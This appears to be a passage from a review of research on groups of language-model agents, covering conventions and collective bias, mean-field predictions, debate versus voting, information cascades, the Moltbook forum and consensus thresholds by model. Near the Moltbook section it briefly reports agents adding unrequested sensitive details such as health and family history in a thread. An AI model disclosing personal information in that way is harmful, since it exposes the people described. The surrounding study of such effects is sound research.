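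The objection is stronger for richer simulations. In Project Sid, researchers placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft and reported that the agents took up specialised jobs, such as farming and mining, and followed collective rules about taxes. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the training data probably contain many descriptions of such societies, so it is hard to tell whether the agents developed these roles together or retrieved them from their training.

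Anagnou and Salge raise the separate concern that the experimenters supplied the reward for matching. Theorists already knew that such rewards produce conventions. The naming experiment therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when rewarded for matching, but not which conventions they would form without that reward.

### Testing groups of every size

Ashery and colleagues mostly compared single agents with groups of 24. Flint and colleagues, a team with the same lead researcher, studied how the outcome changes as the group grows. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. The agents chose between two words, with the same points and the same memory of five encounters as in the earlier study. The team selected the 11 word pairs, which included *man* and *woman*, *old* and *young*, and *Black* and *White*, because earlier research had found them sensitive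 to social bias.

Running thousands of language models at once would cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a lookup table. An encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents can choose either word. An agent that remembers up to five encounters has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. In the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory state in the table and chooses a word at random with the probabilities listed there.

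This shortcut works only if the table matches what the model does when it writes its answers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this in an earlier version of the paper. They had Phi-4 answer 1,000 times for each of 64 memory states, and its answers differed significantly from the table in four of them, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran live groups of Phi-4 and Llama agents for three word pairs, and the outcomes closely matched the simulated ones at each group size.

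### How a group amplifies, creates or reverses a bias

The team first ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents for every model and word pair, and compared each group's final choice with what an agent with no memory prefers. They found three kinds of change:

- **Amplification:** agents slightly prefer a word, and the group settles on it more often than that preference would suggest. Llama and GPT-4o groups did this with *Mexican* over *American*.
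- **Creation:** agents have no preference, but the group does. Both models' groups favoured *African* over *White*.
- **Reversal:** agents prefer one word and the group usually settles on the other. Single agents preferred *straight* to *gay*, but both models' groups favoured *gay*.

The standard naming game can explain amplification. If every agent has the same small, fixed preference for a word, agents agree on that word in slightly more encounters, more of them remember it, and its lead grows. But a fixed preference can't create a bias where none existed or reverse an existing one. Both require agents whose preference depends on what they remember.

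A made-up example shows how interaction can reverse agents' initial preference. Suppose agents choose between two words, A and B, and pick A 60% of the time in their first encounter. After a match they repeat the word, but after a mismatch they choose B 80% of the time. In the first encounter, 36% of pairs match on A, 16% match on B and 48% mismatch. In the next one, B's share rises from 40% to about 54% (0.16 + 0.48 × 0.8).

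Single-agent tests therefore predict group behaviour poorly. With *her* and *his*, the four models have nearly identical starting preferences, yet Qwen and Phi groups settle on *her* while GPT-4o and Llama groups settle on *his*. The strength of these effects also varies by model. In groups of 24, GPT-4o shows only mild collective bias, while Llama groups choose the same word almost every time.

### What changes as the group grows

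For every model and word pair, larger groups were more likely to settle on the favoured word. GPT-4o agents start out neutral between *White* and *African*. The table shows how often groups of different sizes chose *African* in runs that reached agreement.

| Number of agents | Probability of settling on *African* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

A test with ten agents would have suggested a moderate preference with frequent exceptions, but with 1,000 agents using the same model, prompt and memory length, there are effectively no exceptions.

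Group size can also change which word agents settle on. A single Llama agent favours *straight* over *gay*, as do groups of up to five, but groups of six or more favour *gay*. Small groups often agree within a few rounds, so their first choices strongly influence the result. Larger groups take longer, and their agents spend more time with mixed memories, which may lead the model to favour *gay*.

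Above a certain group size, the same word wins every time the group agrees. This threshold ranges from two agents for Llama with the pair *short* and *tall* to about 10,000 for Qwen with *Black* and *White*. The agents' first choices don't predict these thresholds, since Qwen's agents start out neutral on all 11 pairs.

### The mean-field equation

To explain why large groups become predictable, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, a set of equations for a very large group in which each member responds to the average state of the rest. Instead of following individual agents, it follows the fraction of agents in each memory state. If *x*ₖ is the fraction in state *k*, it changes according to

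d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The double sum counts agents that end an encounter in state *k*. In a well-mixed group, the chance that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*), which comes from the lookup table, is the probability that this encounter leaves the first agent in state *k*. For example, if agents in state *i* choose M with probability 0.9 and agents in state *j* choose it with probability 0.2, the first agent adds "I chose M, my partner chose Q" to its memory with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If its memory is full, the oldest encounter drops out. The term −*x*ₖ removes the agents that were in state *k* before their encounter, and the sum adds back any that end up there again.

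Ashery and colleagues measured the first few steps for Llama 3.1 choosing between M and Q. Averaged over equally likely memories, the share of agents choosing M is 50.8% in the first encounter, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. A prediction based on only the first two encounters would have been that Q wins. The mean-field equation continues this kind of calculation across all 1,365 states, weighting each state by its actual frequency.

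The equation contains no random numbers, so a group that starts with empty memories can follow only one path. Chance makes real groups stray from this path, but larger groups stray less. If agents choose between two words at random, the share choosing one of them typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, and by 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. Chance can therefore easily outweigh a weak pull towards one word in the small group, but almost never does in the large one.

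The path ends at a fixed point, a state in which the fractions no longer change. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point if agents whose memories contain only that word always choose it. The team calculated whether such an agreement would last after a small disturbance. The fixed point is stable if the number of deviating agents then shrinks. If the number grows, the group moves away from the fixed point.

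For most models and word pairs, the favoured word's fixed point is stable, and sometimes the other word's is too. With GPT-4o, agreement on *White* and agreement on *African* are both stable, according to the 2025 version of the paper. A large group that already agreed on *White* would keep using it, but a group with empty memories starts in the basin of attraction for *African*, the set of starting states that lead to agreement on that word. Chance can carry a small group into the other basin, which is why groups of three settle on *White* about 40% of the time.

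Some large groups never agree. When Llama agents choose between *less* and *more*, agreement on either word is unstable, so the group keeps using both. Large Llama groups also often fail to agree on *old* or *young*. So although luck no longer decides the outcome in large groups, that outcome may not be agreement.

The equation also clarifies what "no member shows alone" means. An agent with an empty memory gives no sign of the group's preference. But the lookup table of a single agent's responses and the rules of the game are together enough to predict what a very large group will do. This prediction takes a long calculation, which makes the collective bias weakly emergent. To anticipate it, a tester would need to examine how the model responds to all the memories a group might produce.

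Anagnou and Salge conclude that group size can determine whether a convention counts as a social norm. They require a norm to be partly arbitrary, meaning that similar groups could have settled on different ones, as countries did with which side of the road to drive on. Small groups of GPT-4o agents meet this requirement because they can settle on either *White* or *African*, but groups of 1,000 don't because they always make the same choice. The large groups' preference still emerges from interaction, since their members start without it.

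### How far these results reach

Each simulation used identical copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Real multi-agent systems often mix models and restrict which agents can communicate. The four models differ so much that a mixed group might behave unlike any of them, and a sparse network could let different parts of a population keep different words. Flint and colleagues leave both possibilities to future work. The models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the thresholds describe only those four models.

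The agents had only two words to choose from, which kept the number of memory states manageable. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Collective bias still appeared in neutral agents and grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether reversal occurs in this version. A different task might also change the underlying probabilities, since a model's preference between two words in a points game may not carry over to a conversation about people.

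Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment", the term in their paper's title, for a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses. This is narrower than its normal meaning in AI safety research, where it describes systems whose behaviour conflicts with human values or intentions. A group that settles on *African* has not judged or described anyone, because the words in this game don't refer to anything. The researchers make no claim about which word a group ought to choose. Measuring harm would require a task in which the group's choice affects people, such as selecting job applicants.

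## How to tell an effect of interaction from the sum of separate agents

Suppose a thousand copies of a model answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. Each copy picks the right option 40% of the time and each of two wrong options 30% of the time. On average, the right answer gets 400 votes and each wrong answer gets 300. Chance rarely closes a gap of 100 votes, so the most common answer is right more than 99.9% of the time, even though each copy is wrong 60% of the time.

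This is aggregation, not emergence from interaction, because no copy influences another. The vote amplifies a slight preference that every copy already has. One copy answering the question a thousand times, with no memory of its earlier answers, would do just as well. Voting can also make the group less accurate than a single copy. If each copy picks one particular wrong option 40% of the time and the right one 30%, the vote is almost always wrong.

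### Which comparisons a claim needs

The thousand copies easily beat a single agent, so beating one is not enough to show that interaction matters. The group also has to differ from the same number of isolated agents that use the same total computation and have their outputs combined by the same rule. Five agents that answer once and then revise three times produce 20 answers, so a fair vote among isolated agents would also use 20.

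Agents in a discussion reconsider their answers several times and read longer prompts, and either could change their answers even if the messages were worthless. An experimenter can test this by removing the messages and having each agent revise its own answer alone the same number of times, or by giving each agent messages from a different group.

| Comparison group | Explanation that it tests |
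|---|---|
| One agent | A single member already behaves this way |
| *N* isolated agents with the same computation | More attempts and a vote are enough |
| *N* agents with messages cut | Repeated revision is enough |
| *N* agents with messages shuffled | Reading text of this kind is enough |

Replacing an agent's incoming messages with shuffled ones from another group working on the same question removes the back-and-forth between agents but leaves clues to the answer, while using messages about an unrelated question removes both. The prompts should otherwise be identical, since an agent may behave differently merely because its prompt describes it as part of a group.

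### Claims without a metric

All of these comparisons require a measure of the behaviour, which most of the literature lacks. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few define a clear metric for it. Most describe what the agents did and report the most notable episodes.

La Malfa's team also distinguishes the use of "emergence" for model size from its use for groups of agents. They note that in multi-agent systems, researchers use the word for behaviour that one cannot predict from a static analysis of the agents and their environment. They want a definition that experiments could prove wrong, like those in older multi-agent research.

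The best-known work that La Malfa's team criticizes is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its 25 agents had houses, jobs and friends, and they coordinated a Valentine's Day party. La Malfa's team accepts that a nudge to one agent led others into complex behaviour, but objects that Park's paper never addresses emergence formally. They call the results of Project Sid, the Minecraft society, primarily observational, because its researchers let the system run for a long time and then described what they found interesting. In both cases, they ask whether the behaviour is emergent or just what powerful general-purpose models do.

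The comparison groups would help answer this. Agents could go to the party only if they had heard about it, so attendance depended on messages. But a single agent can pass on an invitation, and a chain of such steps may be enough to produce the party. For Project Sid, an experimenter could place each agent in its own copy of the Minecraft world. If these isolated agents also became farmers and miners in similar proportions, the specialised jobs would not be an effect of interaction.

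La Malfa and colleagues also report the opposing view that benchmarks miss the point of open-ended simulations. Biologists recognised flocks and ant colonies as emergent by observing them, and economists did the same with market crashes. This is a good defence of observation as a way to discover things, but a weaker defence of the resulting claims, because anyone who picks the most striking episodes from a long run will find some that look like coordination. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar warning about searching many combinations of tasks and metrics for jumps.

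### Information that agents carry only together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a metric based on synergy, which is information that variables provide together but not separately. Riedl applies it to predicting a group's future. For example, two agents' guesses might together predict whether the group's next total will be too high, even though neither guess predicts it alone.

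The test uses a guessing game without conversation. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50 and try to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing, but they still interact because each guess affects the feedback they all receive.

Agents that all reason in the same way usually get stuck. If the target is 153 and all ten agents guess 15, the total is 150, which is too low. If they all then guess 16, the total is 160, which is too high. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 153 only if its members guess different numbers, such as seven guessing 15 and three guessing 16.

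Riedl's analysis works in four steps:

1. Record whether each guess was high or low relative to an equal share of the target.
2. Measure how much the current guesses reveal about the next round.
3. Separate what single agents reveal from what they reveal only jointly.
4. Shuffle the records and repeat the calculation, to see what scores chance produces.

Riedl carries out the third step in two main ways. One takes each pair of agents and measures the synergy in their current guesses about their next guesses. The other looks at the whole group and calculates

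*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's total error in round *t*, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess in that round, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts its error in the next round better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. *S* can miss real synergy because it subtracts information shared by several agents several times.

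Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

The pairwise test found significant synergy in about 32% of groups. Only 3.5% of groups had a significant whole-group score when tested individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test that combined all the groups was still highly significant, so the evidence for this score is a weak tendency across many groups rather than a clear effect in a typical group.

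Agents with personas were more likely to settle into consistent roles, such as always guessing a little high, and the added instruction to think about others strengthened this tendency. After Riedl removed time trends, the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. The best pair predicted it about as well as all three, so Riedl attributes the groups' stability to agents aligning with the shared feedback rather than to a complex three-way arrangement.

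Shared feedback is also the main difficulty for the test. All ten agents receive "too high" at once, so their guesses would move together even if no agent took the others into account. Riedl therefore simulated agents that mechanically halve the remaining range, subtracted their behaviour, and measured what was left. In a version that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups told to think about others showed pairwise synergy beyond this baseline. When Riedl instead removed a straight-line trend over time, only the other two conditions showed synergy. The test gives reasonable evidence of some joint structure, but the choice of baseline affects which prompt appears to produce it.

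Riedl shuffles the recorded guesses after the game rather than shuffling what agents receive during it. This can show that a pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it can't show what the agents would have done without one another.

A positive score doesn't mean that the group performs well. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents share. Riedl does not claim that groups beat a lone agent in this game. A lone agent that controlled the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time.

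### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again, usually for a few rounds, before a final vote. Researchers often credit the discussion for any improvement over a single agent. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting by also taking a vote on the agents' first answers, before they had read one another's.

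They used five agents and seven benchmarks on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. They tried nine forms of debate, with three patterns of communication and two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five isolated agents with a majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
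| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

Voting among isolated agents did better on average than debate. It also used less computation, because the vote needs five answers per question and even the shortest debate needs 15. Debate did slightly better on some benchmarks, including the medical questions with Qwen. A study that compared only the best debate with a single agent would have found a clear benefit from debating, because it would not have tested voting alone.

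Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model that treats an agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and gives the answer matching its colour. After reading the others' answers, it adds one matching ball for each answer, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each answer is right with probability 0.6, so each agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones on average. It then has nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%.

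A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. The belief rises in some debates and falls in others, but the average change is zero.

The model also suggests why debate can do worse than voting. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion makes all five agree without making them more accurate, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the five votes carry no more information than one.

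The drop is larger on the arithmetic benchmark. With Qwen, a single agent scored 81% and the vote 99%, but after three rounds in which every agent read all the others, the group scored only 67%. Agreement alone should have lowered the group's score only to roughly that of a single agent. The agents may have talked one another out of correct answers, which would be a harmful effect of interaction. But they might also have got worse by repeatedly revising their own sums. Choi's team did not report a version in which agents revised without reading one another's messages, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

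Agents in the urn model count answers but never judge the reasons behind them, which is what debate is supposed to add, so it is not surprising that discussion has no average effect. Later work changes this assumption. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also form a private critique of what they have read. If training makes these critiques favour the truth, belief in the right answer rises on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets agents attach a confidence score to their answers, which has the same effect if more confident agents are more often right. It also finds that starting from more varied answers helps, but only by raising the initial chance of success, without changing the average effect of the debate itself.

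Another theorem, by Hu and colleagues (2025), gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) calls this result and Choi's seemingly opposed, but they are compatible because they start from different assumptions about how agents learn from what they read. Each model has to be tested to see which assumptions fit it. Under one protocol, *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports little gain over voting for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but a persistent gain for the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Choi's conclusion therefore holds for the models and debates the team tested, not for debate in general.

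The rule that turns a discussion into a final answer also needs to stay fixed, because a study that changes both the discussion and the rule cannot show which one made the difference. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

### The same moral questions alone and in a group

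Some questions have no correct answer for a vote to find. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were about harming a few people for a greater good, and others were about giving everyone's welfare equal weight.

Each model first answered alone, 12 times per statement. The team then put agents in groups of six, where they took turns in a shared chat for four rounds. The team averaged the agents' final answers. The prompt for the isolated agents also described them as part of a group, so the difference between the two conditions was the exchange of messages.

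For groups that mixed all six models, the baseline was the average of the models' isolated answers. Groups often moved away from this baseline towards the ends of the scale, which averaging cannot explain. For example, if six isolated agents answer 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, their average is 5.5, but a group that ends on 7 has answered higher than any of the agents did alone.

This is better evidence of interaction than a comparison with one agent would be, but the experiment has weaknesses. Erisken and colleagues chose a prompt that led most groups to converge on a single answer, so their choice partly explains the convergence. They attribute many changes of answer to peer pressure, but they relied on a language model to classify the agents' stated reasons. They also didn't test isolated agents that answered four times in a row, and repeated answering might have made answers more extreme even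 without peers.

### Whether a predictable group effect is still emergent

Erisken's team concludes that the answers agents give in isolation don't reliably predict what a group will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show that researchers can predict group behavior by measuring how a single agent responds to others. They studied cascades, in which a post spreads through a social network as agents share it.

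Each of 1,000 agents ran the small model Mistral 7B and followed some of the others. A few agents, the seeds, shared a political post at the start. Each time more of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the program gave the agent the new total and prompted it to decide whether to share the post too. Agents had no memory of earlier decisions.

To predict the result, the researchers measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination, which took about two million queries per post. An agent may get several chances to share, so its probability of having shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

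*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

If the probabilities at one, two and three sharing contacts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the agent declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, so it shares the post about half the time. Mean-field equations combine these probabilities with the number of contacts that agents have to predict how far the cascade spreads. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points at which slightly more seeds make a post spread across the network. Two of the four posts spread a little earlier than predicted.

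The prediction failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored how many contacts each agent had. When a fifth of their contacts had shared a post, agents with ten contacts almost never shared it, while agents with 100 contacts did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On a sparse network, a post supporting gun rights spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%, because agents with few contacts often shared it after seeing a single contact do so. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts hid this tendency, so the prediction missed the cascade.

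Weak emergence is a better definition to use here than unpredictability, because it concerns how a property follows from the parts, not whether anyone has worked it out. If emergence meant unpredictability, these cascades would have stopped being emergent once the researchers had measured *f*. The size of a cascade can't be determined from any single response. To find it, one has to work through how each decision affects later ones, either agent by agent or on average across the network.

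Bedau's definition rules out shortcuts, so on a strict reading it might exclude these cascades, whose average size can be calculated with the mean-field equations. But the equations don't show which agents will share a post in a particular run, and near a tipping point some runs take off while others die out. By the looser standard that researchers use in practice, the cascades are weakly emergent even if they can be predicted. They also pass the isolated-agent test, because without contact the post never spreads beyond the seed agents.

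A failed prediction is likewise poor evidence of emergence, because the researchers may have measured the wrong thing. Erisken's isolated agents never saw a peer's answer, so their scores could not show how they would react to one. The groups' shift to the extremes might be predictable too if researchers measured how each model answers after reading various combinations of answers.

Baumann and Starnini tested one model with one prompt and four posts. They note that the match was expected because their agents respond only to the prompt. Researchers would have more to measure if the agents had memory or different personas, or argued with each other.

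### Claims of emergence on Moltbook

Nobody controls the prompts on an open platform. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than two million registered agents within weeks. Its agents seemed to debate their own consciousness, start a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and write manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this as a sign of emergent machine intelligence.

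Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give a low value, while gaps of ten minutes, two hours and three days give a high one. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

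None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Consciousness claims, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with accounts that posted irregularly. The habit of writing about "my human" echoed the platform's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li also cites a 404 Media investigation, which found that people could post directly as any agent.

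The percentages are rough because technical problems can also make an agent's posting irregular, and an agent that posts on a perfect schedule may be following instructions a person wrote. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown that forced all agents to log in again, but Li interprets it inconsistently, writing in one passage that human-operated accounts return first because their owners notice the outage, and in another that autonomous agents return first because they need no attention. The evidence against the viral stories is stronger than the evidence for any exact share of autonomous agents, because it also includes the platform's instructions and security failures.

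Human steering undermines a claim of emergence because the cause may lie outside the group of agents. If a person writes the founding post of a religion, the religion's appearance isn't evidence of what agents produce together, though its later spread could still be an effect of interaction. Li finds that 91% of the viral material appeared in new posts, not replies, and takes this as a sign of broadcasting. But an agent can read one post and write another on the same theme, so this figure doesn't rule out spread from agent to agent.

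Studies disagree about whether agents on Moltbook influence each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) describe "interaction without influence". They found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that agents' posts seemed to follow from the underlying model or the initial prompt. *MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 agents and reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of particular communities. Both could be right about what they measured, since an agent might copy a community's format without changing its subject matter. Agents in one community might also write alike because their owners gave them similar instructions.

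Imitation of training data is a separate problem. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over four million posts and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. As with Project Sid, the objection is that a model trained on online discussions would probably produce something like a human forum even if the agents had no effect on one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook is largely a "thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour or has social behaviour of a different kind. A single model asked to write for a forum of AIs might well produce a post about consciousness, so the theme may not depend on interaction between agents.

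Studies of Moltbook usually lack the data to tell an effect of interaction from the sum of separate agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of claims about identity, did not verify that all the accounts were non-human. It names the lack of a comparable human forum as its most important gap. Comparison with such a forum would show whether a pattern is specific to agents, but not whether interaction causes it.

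Influence within a single conversation is easier to see. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a thread in which a neutral prompt drew no sensitive information at first. Early replies then introduced details such as a name, an employer and health information, and later agents added family history that nobody had asked for. According to the study, seeing earlier messages is enough to influence agents, even if they don't adopt the community's norms. An experimenter could test this by giving copies of the later agents the same opening post without the early replies. A similar test of the whole platform would run two closed copies of Moltbook without human users, one in which agents read one another's posts and one in which they read posts recorded from a separate group.

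## How the capability of the model changes what a group does

Suppose 50 copies of a weak model fail to agree on a letter and 50 copies of a stronger model succeed. The agreement depends on what the agents exchange, but the difference between the two groups comes from the model. To separate the effects of the model and group size, an experimenter has to vary them independently, ideally by running every model at every group size. Varying just one measures its effect while the other is fixed, but only the full grid can show whether the effect of group size depends on the model. If going from 10 agents to 100 destroys agreement with the weak model and makes no difference with the strong one, then the conclusion that large groups fail to agree applies only to the weak model.

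Comparing a larger group with a smaller one shows the effect of the number of agents only if nothing else differs between them. This is hard to arrange because adding agents often also lengthens prompts, reduces the computation for each agent or changes incentives. Each of these has affected a published result.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, came close to running the full grid of models and group sizes, with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent holds one of two opinions, and the group starts evenly split. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it every other agent's current opinion, listed under random names. The agent replies with the opinion it supports. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own previous opinion.

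The names of the opinions matter because most models are strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". The team therefore called the opinions *k* and *z* and kept swapping the two letters at random to cancel any remaining bias. Without bias, 50 isolated agents would all pick the same opinion about once in 560 trillion attempts, so such agreement must come from what the agents learn about one another. This counts as emergence from interaction, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard of Flint Ashery and colleagues, because the program shows each agent the whole group's opinions.

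The team describes the group by its average opinion, *m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*, where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of agents on each side. A 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely follows an S-shaped curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses either side with equal probability, and at very high values it always joins the larger side. When the group is split 60–40, an agent joins the majority 58% of the time if β is 0.8, 65% if it is 1.5 and 77% if it is 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that did not fit the formula, since it sometimes went against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which each atom responds to the average direction of all the others.

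### Two thresholds for agreement

If an agent's opinion counts as +1 or −1, its average value after an update is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(β*m*). A large group therefore drifts until *m* = tanh(β*m*). An even split, *m* = 0, always solves this equation, but it isn't always stable. For small *m*, tanh(β*m*) is roughly β*m*, so a small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

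Take a group that starts at *m* = 0.2. With β = 0.8, applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.16, 0.13, 0.10 and eventually 0, the only solution. With β = 1.5, it gives 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and eventually about 0.86. (A group that leans the other way ends at −0.86.)

At *m* = 0.86, 93% of the agents hold the same opinion. Even an agent that sees unanimous support for one opinion picks the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β), which is about 5% for β = 1.5. At that rate, a group of ten will often have moments with no dissenters, but a group of 1,000 will always have dozens. The expected number of dissenters in a nearly unanimous group of *N* agents is about *N* × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds (ln *N*)/2. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating how far *m* fluctuates. The threshold is about 1.5 for 20 agents, 2.3 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000.

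Below β = 1, the group stays close to evenly split. Between 1 and (ln *N*)/2, it has a lasting majority with some dissenters and can agree fully only through a rare coincidence. The expected wait for full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, *N*, so in practice a large group never reaches it. Above (ln *N*)/2, the group agrees quickly, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

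### How many agents each model can bring to agreement

The minimum β a group needs rises with its size, but for most of the models the actual β falls. The two are equal at the critical group size. The last three columns of the table show what the measured critical sizes imply for groups of 20, 50 and 500.

| Model | Critical group size | 20 agents | 50 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | Agree | Don't agree | Don't agree |
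| GPT-4o | about 80 | Agree | Agree | Don't agree |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The effect of group size on agreement depends on the model. Increasing the group from 20 agents to 50 prevents Llama 3 agents from agreeing but not GPT-4o agents, and increasing it from 50 to 500 prevents GPT-4o agents from agreeing but not GPT-4 Turbo agents.

Direct simulations support this. In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed, an average of ten updates per agent. Another simulation started with a group of 150 Llama 3 agents. Whenever a group failed to agree, it was split by opinion and the parts continued separately. The splitting stopped once the groups were small enough, and one with 25 agents agreed quickly.

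The critical size rises roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare this to a trend among primates, whose typical group size rises with the relative size of the neocortex. They note that the critical size for the most capable models exceeds the figure of about 200 usually given for informal human groups. The comparison is loose, because the human figure estimates how many personal relationships someone can maintain, while the models' task is to read a list of letters.

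The fit also covers at most eight models. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, so the team could give only a lower bound for it. The result for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. MMLU measures capability rather than scale. The contrast between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus at 50 agents is the closest this experiment comes to showing a group behaviour that emerges with scale, because the two models belong to the same family, but Anthropic hasn't published the size of either.

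### Newer models and a missing tally

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) used the same prompt to measure β for six models, some of them much newer. β stayed at the top of the measurable range for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, both reasoning models, however long the list was. It stayed at about 1.9 for a DeepSeek chat model, and fell as the group grew for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Itkin concludes that the first three models have no critical group size.

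This conclusion uses the lower threshold, β = 1, so the absolute sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o's limit, for instance, is about 900 instead of 80. The choice of threshold matters most for DeepSeek. Under the higher threshold, a constant β of 1.9 would allow full agreement only in groups of up to about 45. But Itkin also reports that agents always followed a majority of 75%, whereas the curve with β = 1.9 predicts that they would follow it 87% of the time. The curve doesn't describe small and large majorities equally well, so a single value of β isn't enough to determine whether a large DeepSeek group would become unanimous.

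When Itkin added a sentence to GPT-4o's prompt giving the number of supporters on each side, β stopped falling with group size, which removed the model's critical size. The limit had come from having to count supporters in a list that grew longer with the group. GPT-4o's β also stayed flat when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy on simple counting tasks as lists got longer. GPT-4o could apparently count the list but did not do so reliably when asked for an opinion. Its critical size therefore depends partly on the prompt.

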